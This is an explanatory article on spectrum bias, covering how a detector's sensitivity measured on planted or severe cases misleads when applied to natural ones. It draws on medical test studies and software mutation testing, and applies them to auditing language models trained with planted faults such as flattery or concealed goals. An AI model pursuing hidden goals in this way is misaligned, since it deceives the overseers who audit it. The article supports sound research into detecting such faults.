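# Spectrum bias: measuring a detector's sensitivity on unrepresentative cases

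## Sensitivity and why it depends on the cases tested

Spectrum bias is the error of measuring how well a test works on one group of cases and then relying on that figure for a group with a different make-up. The idea comes from medicine, where a test that picks up nearly every advanced case of a disease may miss many of the early ones. Researchers who inspect AI systems for hidden faults have run into the same problem. An inspection method might find nine in ten of the unwanted behaviours that its developers deliberately trained into a set of language models, but that figure may not hold for unwanted behaviours that nobody planted.

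Many of these methods belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. White-box methods read or change the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. Researchers need to test both kinds on models with known faults, but nobody has a full list of the faults in an ordinary model. They therefore train faults into a model, such as flattering its users or pursuing a concealed goal, and check whether the method finds them. A model with a planted fault is called a test model, or "model organism". A naturally arising problem is one that ordinary training produced without anyone intending to create a test case.

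### The two rates and a gap in their definition

A test's sensitivity, or detection rate, is the share of cases with the problem that the test detects. Its specificity is the share of cases without the problem that it passes as clean. Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, traces both terms to Yerushalmy, who introduced them in 1947. A test can score perfectly on either measure by giving up the other. For example, a test that reports the problem in every case has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the specificity.

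Measuring sensitivity or specificity requires a reference standard, an independent method of determining whether a case really has the problem. For a suspected cancer, it might be a biopsy. For a planted behaviour, it is mostly the researchers' own knowledge of what they trained in, which is a large part of the appeal of planting. The reference standard also defines where the problem begins, which affects both rates. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter by Thomas Newman and Michael Kohn, describes a test for narrowed leg arteries whose sensitivity was 73% when the investigators counted any narrowing of at least 50% as disease. When they counted only narrowings of at least 70%, sensitivity rose to 86% and specificity fell from 83% to 76%. The rates changed, even though the test was the same, because the stricter definition moved the milder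 cases from the diseased group to the healthy group.

The usual definition of sensitivity is also incomplete, as *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out. It refers to the people who have the disease without specifying whether that means those in the study, those in a given country, or everyone. For most tests, sensitivity depends on which group is meant, because populations differ in how severe their cases are, and often in what other conditions the patients have. Ledley and Lusted, in early work on the logic of diagnosis, mistakenly took sensitivity to depend on the biology of the disease and not on the population, which would mean that any group of patients with the disease could be used to measure it.

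A spectrum is the mix of kinds and degrees of a problem, and of problem-free cases, in a group under test. Spectrum bias is the error of applying a sensitivity or specificity measured on one spectrum to a group with another. Ransohoff and Feinstein described this error in 1978 without using the name, according to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Usher-Smith and her colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect", because variation between subgroups is inherent in how tests perform. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, keep "bias" for variation that also changes the likelihood ratios, meaning how far a test result should shift the odds that a case has the problem. Usher-Smith's objection to "bias" seems fair as far as it goes, because the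 variation leads to error only when someone applies a figure from one group to another.

### Overall sensitivity is a weighted sum

Divide the cases that have the problem into strata, subgroups similar enough that a single sensitivity will do for each. The sensitivity over the whole group is the sum, over the strata, of the share of cases in the stratum times the sensitivity in the stratum:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

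Here each w is a stratum's share of the cases, so the w's add up to 1, and each s is the sensitivity within that stratum. The formula is simple arithmetic and holds however the test works.

Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced cases and 40% of early ones. In a group with 80 advanced cases for every 20 early ones, its sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84. In a group with 20 advanced cases for every 80 early ones, its sensitivity is 0.51. Studies of these two groups would therefore report very different sensitivities for the same test.

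The same test would find 90% of cases in a group where about 91% were advanced. A second test that found 90% of advanced cases and 90% of early cases would have the same overall sensitivity in that group, so someone who saw only that figure couldn't tell the two tests apart. But in a group with only early cases, the first test would find 40% and the second would find 90%.

Testing ten times as many cases in the same 80:20 mix would narrow the confidence interval around 84%, but it would still estimate sensitivity for that mix, which is the wrong quantity for anyone whose own cases run 20:80.

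The UCSF chapter gives a real example. On an ultrasound scan at 13 weeks of pregnancy, the absence of a visible nasal bone is a sign of Down syndrome. In one large study, 229 of 333 fetuses with Down syndrome had no visible nasal bone, a sensitivity of 69%. The investigators had left out 295 fetuses with other chromosomal abnormalities, of which only 95 (32%) had no visible nasal bone. Newman and Kohn argue that a doctor who uses the scan to decide whether to offer an invasive test wants to catch any chromosomal abnormality. For that purpose the two groups should be combined, with weights of 53% and 47%, which gives a sensitivity of 52%.

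Most published figures are sums of this kind, reported without their parts. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, complains that studies tend to report weighted averages across broad populations, when a doctor usually needs the figure for a particular patient's subgroup. If a study reports its strata separately, a reader can apply other weights, as a later section does for detection rates in AI models. But a stratum that the study never sampled has zero weight in its result, and reweighting can't supply the missing sensitivity.

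### Scores and cut-offs

The identity doesn't explain why a test might detect 95% of one stratum and 40% of another. For many tests, the reason is that they produce a score and count it as positive only above a chosen cut-off. The score might be the concentration of a hormone in the blood, or a number that a detector computes from a model's activations. *Variation of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and predictive values with disease prevalence* (Brenner and Gefeller, 1997) works out the consequences of basing a yes-or-no diagnosis on such a continuous trait. The cases a test gets wrong are those close to the cut-off, so its sensitivity depends on how many cases lie there.

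A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the scores of clean cases follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a cut-off of 1.64 passes 95% of them. Suppose also that the scores of cases with the problem have the same spread but a higher mean. The test detects 91% of these cases if their mean score is 3, but only 26% if it is 1.

Sensitivity falls unevenly between those two points. It is 99% for cases that average 4, then drops by 8 percentage points from 4 to 3, another 27 from 3 to 2, and another 38 from 2 to 1. A trial on very conspicuous cases therefore covers only the flat part of the curve, where even a sizeable difference in difficulty hardly changes sensitivity. A detection rate in the high nineties reveals little about how steeply sensitivity drops for less conspicuous cases. Whether planted behaviours leave a stronger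 trace in a model's activations than naturally arising ones is an empirical question. If they do, the detection rate would fall in this way for the naturally arising ones.

Severity is not the only factor that affects scores. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* adds a patient's other illnesses, some of which can cause a false negative. Strata can also differ in kind rather than in severity. The other chromosomal abnormalities in the nasal-bone study are different conditions from Down syndrome, and the sign is less common in them. Similarly, a detector for AI models could do well on one fault at every level of severity and badly on a different fault.

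### When the clean cases are too clean

Specificity likewise depends on the mix of cases without the problem. Healthy volunteers are easy for a test to tell apart from patients, but in actual use the people without the disease have come to the doctor for some reason, often with a condition that resembles it. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone whose blood level rises in heart failure, but also in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. In Newman and Kohn's example, a blood test for inflammation will look less specific for appendicitis among young women with abdominal pain than among men, because some of the women will have an inflamed fallopian tube, which also raises the result.

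If the clean cases met in use in the invented example are look-alikes that average 1 instead of 0, the cut-off at 1.64 passes only 74% of them, compared with 95% in the trial. The UCSF chapter treats the healthy group's effect on specificity as separate from the sick group's effect on sensitivity, which is correct as long as the cut-off stays the same. However, people rarely tolerate that many false alarms. To pass 95% of the look-alikes, they would have to raise the cut-off to 2.64, which would also lower the sensitivity.

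| Average score of cases with the problem | Share found, cut-off 1.64 | Share found, cut-off 2.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99% | 91% |
| 3 | 91% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 26% |
| 1 | 26% | 5% |

An easy set of clean cases can also inflate a detection rate, because it allows a cut-off that flags more cases. The choice of clean models therefore matters in a trial on language models. An unmodified copy of the same model is about the easiest control there is. A model that has had plenty of harmless extra training would be a harder control, and probably closer to what an inspector would encounter.

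### Prevalence and spectrum

People often confuse the spectrum of a problem with its prevalence, which is how common the problem is in the group. A change in prevalence does not by itself alter sensitivity, because sensitivity is calculated only from the cases that have the problem. Adding a thousand clean cases to the group does not change it. If researchers plant a behaviour in half of their test models, and the problem affects one ordinary model in a hundred, that difference alone is no reason to lower the estimated detection rate.

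Prevalence does change how likely a positive result is to be correct. For a test with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 95%, about 94% of flagged cases have the problem when half of all cases have it, but only about 15% do when one in a hundred has it.

In practice, though, prevalence and spectrum tend to change together. Newman and Kohn give two examples, with opposite effects on sensitivity. Iron deficiency is more common in Tanzania than in the United States, and it is also likely to be more severe there, so signs such as pallor should detect a larger share of the cases. Where doctors screen widely for prostate cancer with a blood test, they find more of it, but many of the extra tumours are too small to feel, so the sensitivity of a physical examination falls as prevalence rises.

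The first pattern seems to be more common. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of medical tests, comparing the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence quarter, the odds of detecting a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would change to about 85% and 81%. These are associations across studies, and imperfect reference standards could account for some of them. Murad and colleagues suggest treating prevalence as a stand-in for spectrum, because a very different prevalence may mean that the cases are different too.

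Elie and Coste show how hard it can be to pull the causes apart. They looked at cervical smear tests in 1,781 women. Among women who came for routine screening, 5% had the disease, and the smear had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 94%. Among women whom doctors had referred because of an earlier abnormal smear, 62% had it, and the figures were 93% and 60%. That looks like a textbook spectrum effect, but the people reading the slides knew which women were which. When pathologists read the slides blind and settled their disagreements by consensus, the gap in sensitivity shrank from 23 points to 14, and the gap in specificity from 34 to 15. Some of the original difference, then, probably came from what the readers expected to see. (The screening group also had only 70 women with the disease, so its sensitivity is rather uncertain.)

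Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population in which each person had a true value of some trait, and counted everyone at or above 7 as diseased. The simulated test measured the trait with some error. When they shifted the whole population's values downwards, the disease became rarer and the remaining cases clustered just above the threshold, so sensitivity fell. They then simulated a population with two peaks and few people near the threshold. With 20% of people diseased in both populations, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the first, and 98% and 99% in the second.

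They also give the example of an imaginary doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have one. One report compared infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending the orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. On those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. Another report tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which makes the chance 50%. The doctor uses the correct prevalence in both calculations, and the 28-point gap comes entirely from whom the two studies tested.

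## How unrepresentative patients distorted medical test results

In their 1978 paper, Ransohoff and Feinstein tried to explain why some tests that looked excellent in early studies turned out to be of little use in practice. According to a summary by Usher-Smith and colleagues, one cause was that the studies had covered too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein's two examples were the nitroblue tetrazolium test, a blood test for bacterial infection, and the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that many bowel cancers release.

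### Tests that missed the milder cases

Gold and Freedman described CEA in 1965 after finding it in fetal colon tissue and in colon cancers but not in the healthy adult colon, according to *CEA Monitoring in Colorectal Cancer*. Thomson, Krupey and colleagues (1969) then developed a way to measure it in the blood of patients with bowel cancer, and reported in *The Radioimmunoassay of Circulating Carcinoembryonic Antigen of the Human Digestive System* that the method was highly specific. CEA seemed a good basis for catching the disease early because tumours made the protein and healthy bowels didn't.

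The test was less sensitive in a wider range of patients. Jubert, Talbott and Maycroft (1978), in *Characteristics of adenocarcinomas of the colorectum*, measured CEA in 97 people with bowel cancer before surgery and found a raised level in only 58% of them. The patients with normal levels were more likely to have Dukes A tumours, the earliest stage on a scale from A to D. In a separate series of 60 patients with rectal cancer, the level was normal in the only patient at stage A, and abnormal in about a quarter of patients at stage B, half at stage C and nine in ten at stage D.

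Half of the 60 patients in that series were at stage D, when surgeons could no longer hope to cure them. A study of only these patients would have found a sensitivity of 90%. An early-detection test is meant for patients like the other 30, whose tumours surgeons could still remove, and a study of only those patients would have found a sensitivity of about 30%.

The CEA test also gave false positives. In one early clinical trial, only 1 of 43 healthy people tested positive, but 70% of patients whose bowel was inflamed through its full thickness did, as did a third of those with diverticulitis. Such patients have symptoms that might make a doctor suspect bowel cancer.

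Lachs and colleagues found a similar drop in 1992 with a more ordinary test, the dipstick for urinary tract infections. It detected about 92% of infections in patients whose doctors had strongly suspected one beforehand, and about 56% in patients for whom suspicion was low. The dipstick presumably did better in the first group because those infections were more marked, since doctors suspect an infection when a patient has several typical symptoms. The lower figure is the one that matters to a doctor who uses the dipstick because the symptoms are inconclusive.

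Symptoms seem to matter for scans too. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured silicone breast implants. Accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without them. (This must be a ratio of odds, since no percentage could rise that much.)

### Known cases against healthy controls

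In all these examples the test did better on people who were more obviously ill, so it matters how a study finds its patients. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, distinguish two common ways of finding them. In a cross-sectional study, researchers recruit people with a complaint such as breathlessness, then find out which of them have the disease. In a case-control study, they recruit people already known to have the disease and, separately, people known not to have it. *Design classification and how it is related to critical appraisal tools*, which follows a scheme by Rutjes and colleagues, uses the terms "single-gate" and "two-gate" for much the same distinction.

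Case-control studies are convenient, especially for a rare disease, because researchers don't have to test thousands of people to find a few dozen cases. But the researchers start with people whose disease status is already known, and according to the UCSF chapter, that status is often more clear-cut than it would be in a clinic. Kohn and colleagues call the two extremes the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". The sickest patients inflate sensitivity, and the wellest controls inflate specificity.

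Measuring the size of this error across many tests requires a single number for how well a test separates people with a disease from people without it. Researchers mostly use the diagnostic odds ratio:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has a diagnostic odds ratio of (80/20) × (90/10) = 36, while a test that does no better than chance has a ratio of 1. To measure the effect of a design flaw, researchers take many studies of the same test and divide the ratio from the studies with the flaw by the ratio from the studies without it. The result, called the relative diagnostic odds ratio, is 3 if the ratio is three times as high in the studies with the flaw.

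Lijmer and colleagues also found a figure of three for case-control designs in 1999, in the analysis of 184 studies that Pavlou and colleagues describe. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.0 to 4.5. The next largest effect among the shortcomings they examined was 2.2, for using one reference standard for people who tested positive and another for people who tested negative.

In 2006 Rutjes's group repeated the analysis on 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer had used. Studies of severe cases and healthy controls had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 4.9, but the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the result is compatible with no inflation. Only five studies, in two of the meta-analyses, had used that design. The overestimate was severe in the meta-analysis of a blood test for a class of bacterial infections and much smaller in the one on a questionnaire for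 alcohol abuse. Lijmer's figure of 3.0 is better supported than the 4.9 that people sometimes quote as the size of spectrum bias, but the 2006 result does suggest that the error varies greatly between tests.

Odds ratios are hard to picture, so the table below converts them to sensitivities. For each flawed design, it shows the sensitivity that a study without the flaw would have reported, assuming that the flawed study reported 90% and that the whole difference came from sensitivity.

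| Design | Analysis | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Sensitivity without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cases and a separate control group | 1999 | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 75% (67–82%) |
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 2006 | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) | 65% (19–94%) |
| Data collected retrospectively | 2006 | 1.6 (1.1–2.2) | 85% (80–89%) |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 2006 | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) | 86% (81–90%) |

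Specificity would probably account for some of the difference, too. If a case-control study reported 90% for both sensitivity and specificity and the inflation affected them equally, an odds ratio three times too high would mean both were really about 84%. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that case-control designs and the severity of disease affect results. The sources of error it covered generally affected sensitivity more than specificity. The conversion is therefore rough but not unreasonable. It still shouldn't be used to correct an individual study, because the odds ratios are averages over very different tests.

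### Consecutive patients and awkward results

A study can recruit from the right clinic and still end up with easy cases if the researchers choose which patients to enrol. The usual safeguard is to enrol consecutive patients, meaning everyone who qualifies during some period. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of a quick bedside ultrasound scan that emergency doctors use to look for blood clots in the leg. In two studies that enrolled a total of 146 patients when it was convenient, the scan had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. In a third study, which enrolled 183 consecutive patients, it had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%.

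All three studies used the same reference standard, a fuller scan by radiologists. The third also required the doctors to call every scan positive or negative, even the unclear ones, whereas the other two may have left unclear scans out. Kohn and colleagues think this could explain the gap, because doctors who had to decide on those scans would have got many of them wrong. For the purposes of the test, a patient whose clot barely shows is a mild case, so leaving out unclear scans narrows the spectrum much as recruiting only very ill patients does.

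Skipping patients can raise or lower a test's apparent accuracy. Early studies may leave out complicated cases, which raises it. But if the reference standard is costly or invasive, researchers may leave out the clear-cut cases instead, which lowers it. These opposing biases may explain why Rutjes's group found an effect of non-consecutive enrolment in 2006, while Lijmer had found none on average.

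Some ways of choosing patients can raise sensitivity while lowering the diagnostic odds ratio. In the 2006 analysis, studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had about half the diagnostic odds ratio of studies that chose them by their symptoms (0.5, with an interval of 0.3 to 0.9). This doesn't show that they underestimated sensitivity. In the smear-test data from Elie and Coste, sensitivity was 23 percentage points higher among the referred women than among those who came for screening. The diagnostic odds ratio was only about 20 for the referred women, compared with nearly 40 in the screening group, because specificity was much lower. Someone who wants to know how many problems a test will miss therefore needs its sensitivity, which can't be worked out from a summary of overall accuracy.

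The people without the disease need to be chosen with the same care. Kohn and colleagues describe a large study of B-type natriuretic peptide, the heart-failure hormone, in patients who came to emergency departments short of breath. Of the 842 who did not have acute heart failure, 72 (less than a tenth) had a chronically weak heart but were breathless for some other reason, such as bronchitis. Their hormone levels averaged 346 picograms per millilitre, compared with 110 in the rest. The test's specificity was 76% with these patients included and would have been about 82% without them.

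A flawed study can still be useful if the direction of its error is known. A test that does badly on easy cases will probably do worse in practice, so Kohn and colleagues would accept a poor result from a study of easy cases, though they would not trust a good one. For example, a sensitivity of 50% on the sickest patients is a reason to give up on a test for early disease, but a sensitivity of 95% on those patients doesn't show whether the test can detect early disease.

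### When investigators create the cases

In studies of drug recognition by police, researchers can create the condition to be detected, whereas patients in most medical studies are already ill when researchers meet them. In the United States, specially trained officers examine drivers who may be impaired by drugs and give an opinion on whether they are impaired and by what class of drug. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) reviews the research that prosecutors cite to support these opinions. In one of the studies, Bigelow and colleagues gave volunteers known doses of drugs in a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University and asked officers to examine them.

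This is close to planting a behaviour in a language model, because the investigators decide who has the condition and how strong it is. Bigelow's team gave some of the drugs at more than one dose. According to Kane, the officers were worse at spotting people on the lower dose of every one of those drugs. Yet the study highlighted accuracy figures from high doses, three and six times the usual prescription level.

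The highlighted figures also covered only the people whom officers judged to be intoxicated. Of those people, 98.7% had received an active drug, and the officers named the right class of drug for 91.7%. Volunteers who had taken a drug but whom the officers judged sober would not affect either number, so neither is a detection rate, even for high doses.

Kane argues that the two field studies had a similar problem for a different reason. They included only drivers whom police had already arrested for impaired driving. In one study, by Compton, drivers also had to show signs of impairment on a brief check to be included, and 72% of those included had taken more than one drug. Kane calls this "forensic spectrum bias", because police already thought they had a case against the people in the sample.

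He is a severe critic of the programme, and he doesn't report how far accuracy fell between doses. The laboratory result is still useful because the same officers examined people who had taken different amounts of the same drug, so the dose is the most likely explanation for the fall in accuracy. In a comparison between two clinics, age, other illnesses or staff habits might explain a difference in sensitivity.

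### Reviews that found little difference

Some researchers have checked for this kind of error in their reviews and not found it. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies of a rapid test that detects the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria in samples from the spine. The test's sensitivity was 77% (interval 66% to 86%). Four of the studies included control patients who were not suspected of having the disease. When Ye and colleagues removed those four studies, sensitivity was 80% and specificity went from 100% to 99%. They concluded that including these controls had made no material difference.

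That is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against assuming that every case-control study is badly inflated. Only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity widened to between 59% and 92%, so the estimate could be well off in either direction. The four studies also stood out for their unusually healthy controls, which should mainly affect specificity. A DNA test that hardly ever gives a false positive will have high specificity whoever the controls are.

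The choice of reference standard made much more difference in the same review. In the main analysis, tuberculosis was diagnosed from a combination of evidence, such as tissue samples, scans and the response to treatment. When Ye and colleagues instead included only studies that used bacterial culture as the reference standard, sensitivity rose from 77% to 94% and specificity fell to 62%. Spinal tuberculosis often involves very few bacteria, and culture can miss those cases. The cases it confirms therefore probably have more bacteria, which makes them easier for a DNA test to detect. A reference standard can thus narrow the spectrum even if researchers enrol every patient.

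Kohn and colleagues give an example from whooping cough in which we can count the cases that a reference standard misses. Researchers tested 212 patients with fits of coughing and concluded from several tests combined that 27 had the infection. A DNA test was positive in 10 of the 27, a sensitivity of 37%. Culture was positive in only 8, and the DNA test found 5 of those. A study that used culture as the reference standard would have missed the other 19 cases and reported a sensitivity of 62.5% for the DNA test.

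Another recent review, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, found the opposite of what spectrum bias predicts. It covered AI systems that detect dying bone in images of the hip. In eight studies with healthy controls, the systems had a pooled sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 93%. In four studies whose controls had other diseases, which ought to be harder to tell apart from osteonecrosis, the figures were 95% and 96%. But the two groups of studies tested different systems on different patients, and the four harder studies could easily have done better because their systems were better. A fair test would run the same system on both kinds of control.

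*Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* compares studies of a blood marker for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It measures accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The area was 0.90 in six trials that included healthy people among the controls and 0.85 in four that did not. The review calls these results similar but did not test the difference. The gap is in the direction expected from spectrum bias, and the two confidence intervals only just touch, so it is odd to conclude that the choice of controls didn't matter here.

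These reviews give good reason not to apply a standard discount to every case-control result. They compare small numbers of studies that differ in many ways, so they could easily miss an error of 10 or 15 percentage points. The dose experiment and the figures for CEA by stage are more direct evidence, because the test stays the same while the severity varies.

### Whether to call it a bias

Researchers have also long disagreed about the name "spectrum bias". Mulherin and Miller argued in 2002 that a difference in a test's performance between subgroups is an effect, and becomes a bias only if people ignore it. Pavlou and colleagues mention the reasoning behind this view, which is that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. For example, if a test finds 90% of advanced cancers, then 90% is the correct figure for advanced cancers.

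This seems right for patients a doctor might actually see, such as women referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear. It is less convincing for a study that compares very sick patients with healthy volunteers. Each rate may be correct for its own group, but doctors rarely need a test to tell those two groups apart.

Elie and Coste concede that "bias" can mislead, since it usually means that a study was badly designed. They follow Goehring and colleagues in reserving the word for variation that changes the likelihood ratios, because a single overall figure would then give patients the wrong probability of disease. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by the positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and a negative result multiplies them by the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

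Elie and Coste fitted two kinds of statistical model to data from 1,781 women to separate effects from biases. One predicted the smear result from whether a woman had the disease and from her other characteristics, which showed what changed sensitivity or specificity. The other estimated the odds of disease before and after the smear result, and comparing the two gave the likelihood ratios. Smoking, education and European origin seemed to matter when examined one at a time, but not once the models adjusted for age, where the women had come from, and infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes cervical cancer.

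HPV infection made the clearest difference to the smear's accuracy. In the routine readings, the smear detected 95% of disease in women with the virus and 64% in women without it. A negative smear cut the odds of disease to 7% of their previous value in women with the virus, but only to 38% in women without it. Elie and Coste therefore count HPV as a source of bias.

The other factors were less stable. In the routine readings, whether a woman had come for screening or by referral was a source of bias, while age was only an effect. When pathologists read the slides blind, age was a source of bias and screening or referral was only an effect. Elie and Coste suggest that the routine readers' knowledge of whether each woman had been screened or referred created the bias in their readings and probably hid the influence of age. That is plausible, but it means the same factor in the same women can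 be an effect or a bias depending on who reads the slides.

There is a mathematical difficulty with the distinction as well. The two likelihood ratios together determine the sensitivity and the specificity:

sensitivity = LR₊ × (1 − LR₋) ÷ (LR₊ − LR₋)

specificity = (LR₊ − 1) ÷ (LR₊ − LR₋)

Here LR₊ is the positive likelihood ratio and LR₋ the negative one. If sensitivity or specificity really differs between two subgroups, at least one of these ratios must differ too. So when a study finds an effect with no bias, the difference in the ratios must have been too small for the study to detect.

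However, one of the two likelihood ratios can stay the same. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in one group, but 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity in another. The positive likelihood ratio is 9 in both, so a positive result is equally strong evidence of disease in either group. A negative result divides the odds of disease by 9 in the first group, but only by about 3.3 in the second. The difference between the groups therefore matters only if a doctor acts on negative results, for example by sending patients home.

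## Planted and real faults in software testing

Software testing offers better evidence than medicine about how manufactured cases differ from natural ones. Only rare medical studies, like the drug-dosing experiment, can show the difference. Software engineers have long planted faults in programs to find out how good their tests are, and several groups have compared those faults with real ones.

### How and why testers plant faults

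A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. A test suite is a collection of tests, and it detects a fault if the fault causes at least one test to fail.

The simplest way to plant a fault is fault seeding, in which an engineer edits a working program by hand to introduce a plausible mistake. Mutation automates this. A tool makes small standard changes to the program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than" or deleting a statement, and each change produces a separate faulty version called a mutant. The share of mutants that a test suite detects is its mutation score.

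The university course notes *Lecture 2* give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. It returns a if a is less than b, and otherwise returns b. One mutant always returns b. A test with a = 1 and b = 2 detects this mutant, but a test with a = 2 and b = 1 does not, because b is then the right answer. Another mutant replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to". No test can detect it, because when a and b are equal, returning either gives the same result. Mutants like this are called equivalent, and they lower the mutation score unless researchers remove them.

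Automated bug injection is a more elaborate method, used mainly for security bugs. The tool LAVA runs a program on a sample input and looks for parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that corrupts the program's memory when those parts take a particular value, and checks that an input with that value causes a crash.

Researchers plant faults because real faults with known causes are scarce. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, started with 1,179 code changes that the developers of five Java programs had labelled as bug fixes. After they excluded versions that would not compile, faults they could not reproduce, and fixes too tangled up with other changes, only 357 faults remained. Faults in neural networks are even harder to collect. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical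 Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite a survey in which researchers could reproduce only about 3% of the faults reported on two popular websites for programmers. A mutation tool, by contrast, can produce thousands of faults from one program.

### Mutants and faults written by hand

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared planted and real faults in eight programs. The largest, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults corrected during testing and use. The other seven had faults that ten people wrote by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible. Andrews and colleagues generated mutants of all eight programs. For each program, they drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests and measured how many faults and mutants each suite detected.

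| Program | Origin of the faults | Number of faults | Average share of faults detected | Average share of mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Real | 38 | 77% | 75% |
| Replace | Written by hand | 32 | 67% | 93% |
| Printtokens | Written by hand | 7 | 63% | 97% |
| Printtokens2 | Written by hand | 10 | 93% | 99% |
| Schedule | Written by hand | 9 | 66% | 96% |
| Schedule2 | Written by hand | 10 | 63% | 96% |
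| Tcas | Written by hand | 41 | 79% | 90% |
| Totinfo | Written by hand | 23 | 89% | 99% |

In the program Space, the tests found mutants about as often as real faults. In the other programs, they found handwritten faults 6 to 34 percentage points less often than mutants. Andrews and colleagues concluded that mutants are a fair substitute for real faults and that handwritten faults are too hard to find.

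No program had both real and handwritten faults, so this conclusion depends on using the mutants as a common basis for comparison. A single test chosen at random had a 14% chance of exposing a real fault in Space and a 3.5% chance of exposing a handwritten fault in the other programs. Better tests for Space are unlikely to explain this difference, because its tests detected fewer of its mutants than the other programs' tests detected of theirs.

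The handwritten faults were probably hard to detect because Hutchins and colleagues, who created them, had discarded more easy faults than hard ones. They threw out about 38% of the original faults because too many tests detected them, and another 18% because too few did.

Researchers still adjust the difficulty of planted faults in this way. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) rejected the ready-made faults in a public collection as "too trivial" because their average detection rate was 60%. It used mutants instead, after removing duplicate and redundant ones. That may be sensible for comparing test suites, but the real faults in Space, with a detection rate of 77%, would also have been too easy by this standard. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) goes further and has language models write mutants after seeing the tests.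 An extended set of tests missed 65 of these mutants. Of those, 49 were serious bugs that appeared only in unusual cases, and only 9 were equivalent to the original program.

The match between mutants and real faults in Space is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from 38 faults in one program. Just and colleagues report that when Namin and Kakarla repeated the experiment with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation between how many mutants a test suite detected in Space and how many real faults it detected. Both results could be true, because the average detection rates can be the same even if the suites that detect the most mutants are not the ones that detect the most real faults.

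### Real faults that no mutant represents

Just and colleagues used their 357 real faults to study this relationship on a larger scale. The five programs had 321,000 lines of code in total, and the team generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the developers' own test suite with and without a test that exposed the fault. If the suite with the extra test also detected more mutants, they counted the fault as coupled to a mutant. This means, roughly, that a tester trying to catch every mutant would have had reason to write a test that also caught the fault.

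By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. This figure somewhat overstates the coupling, because a new test that runs previously unreached code will usually detect extra mutants whatever the fault is. The number of detected mutants rose in 94% of comparisons where the new test reached new code, but in only 59% where it didn't.

The other 95 faults were not coupled to any mutant. Just and colleagues thought that better mutation tools could represent 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments that a programmer might put in the wrong order. They saw no obvious way to represent the remaining 63, more than a sixth of all the real faults. In 37 of those cases the programmer had used the wrong algorithm and the fix was to rewrite or modify it, so no small standard change to correct code would reproduce the mistake.

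In the weighted sum, these 63 faults belong to strata with zero weight among the mutants, so a test suite could detect every mutant and still miss all 63. Brown, Vaughn and colleagues (2017), in *The Care and Feeding of Wild-Caught Mutants*, tried to narrow the gap by deriving mutants from changes that programmers had made. This should add some of the missing kinds of fault, but only those that can be copied from one program to another.

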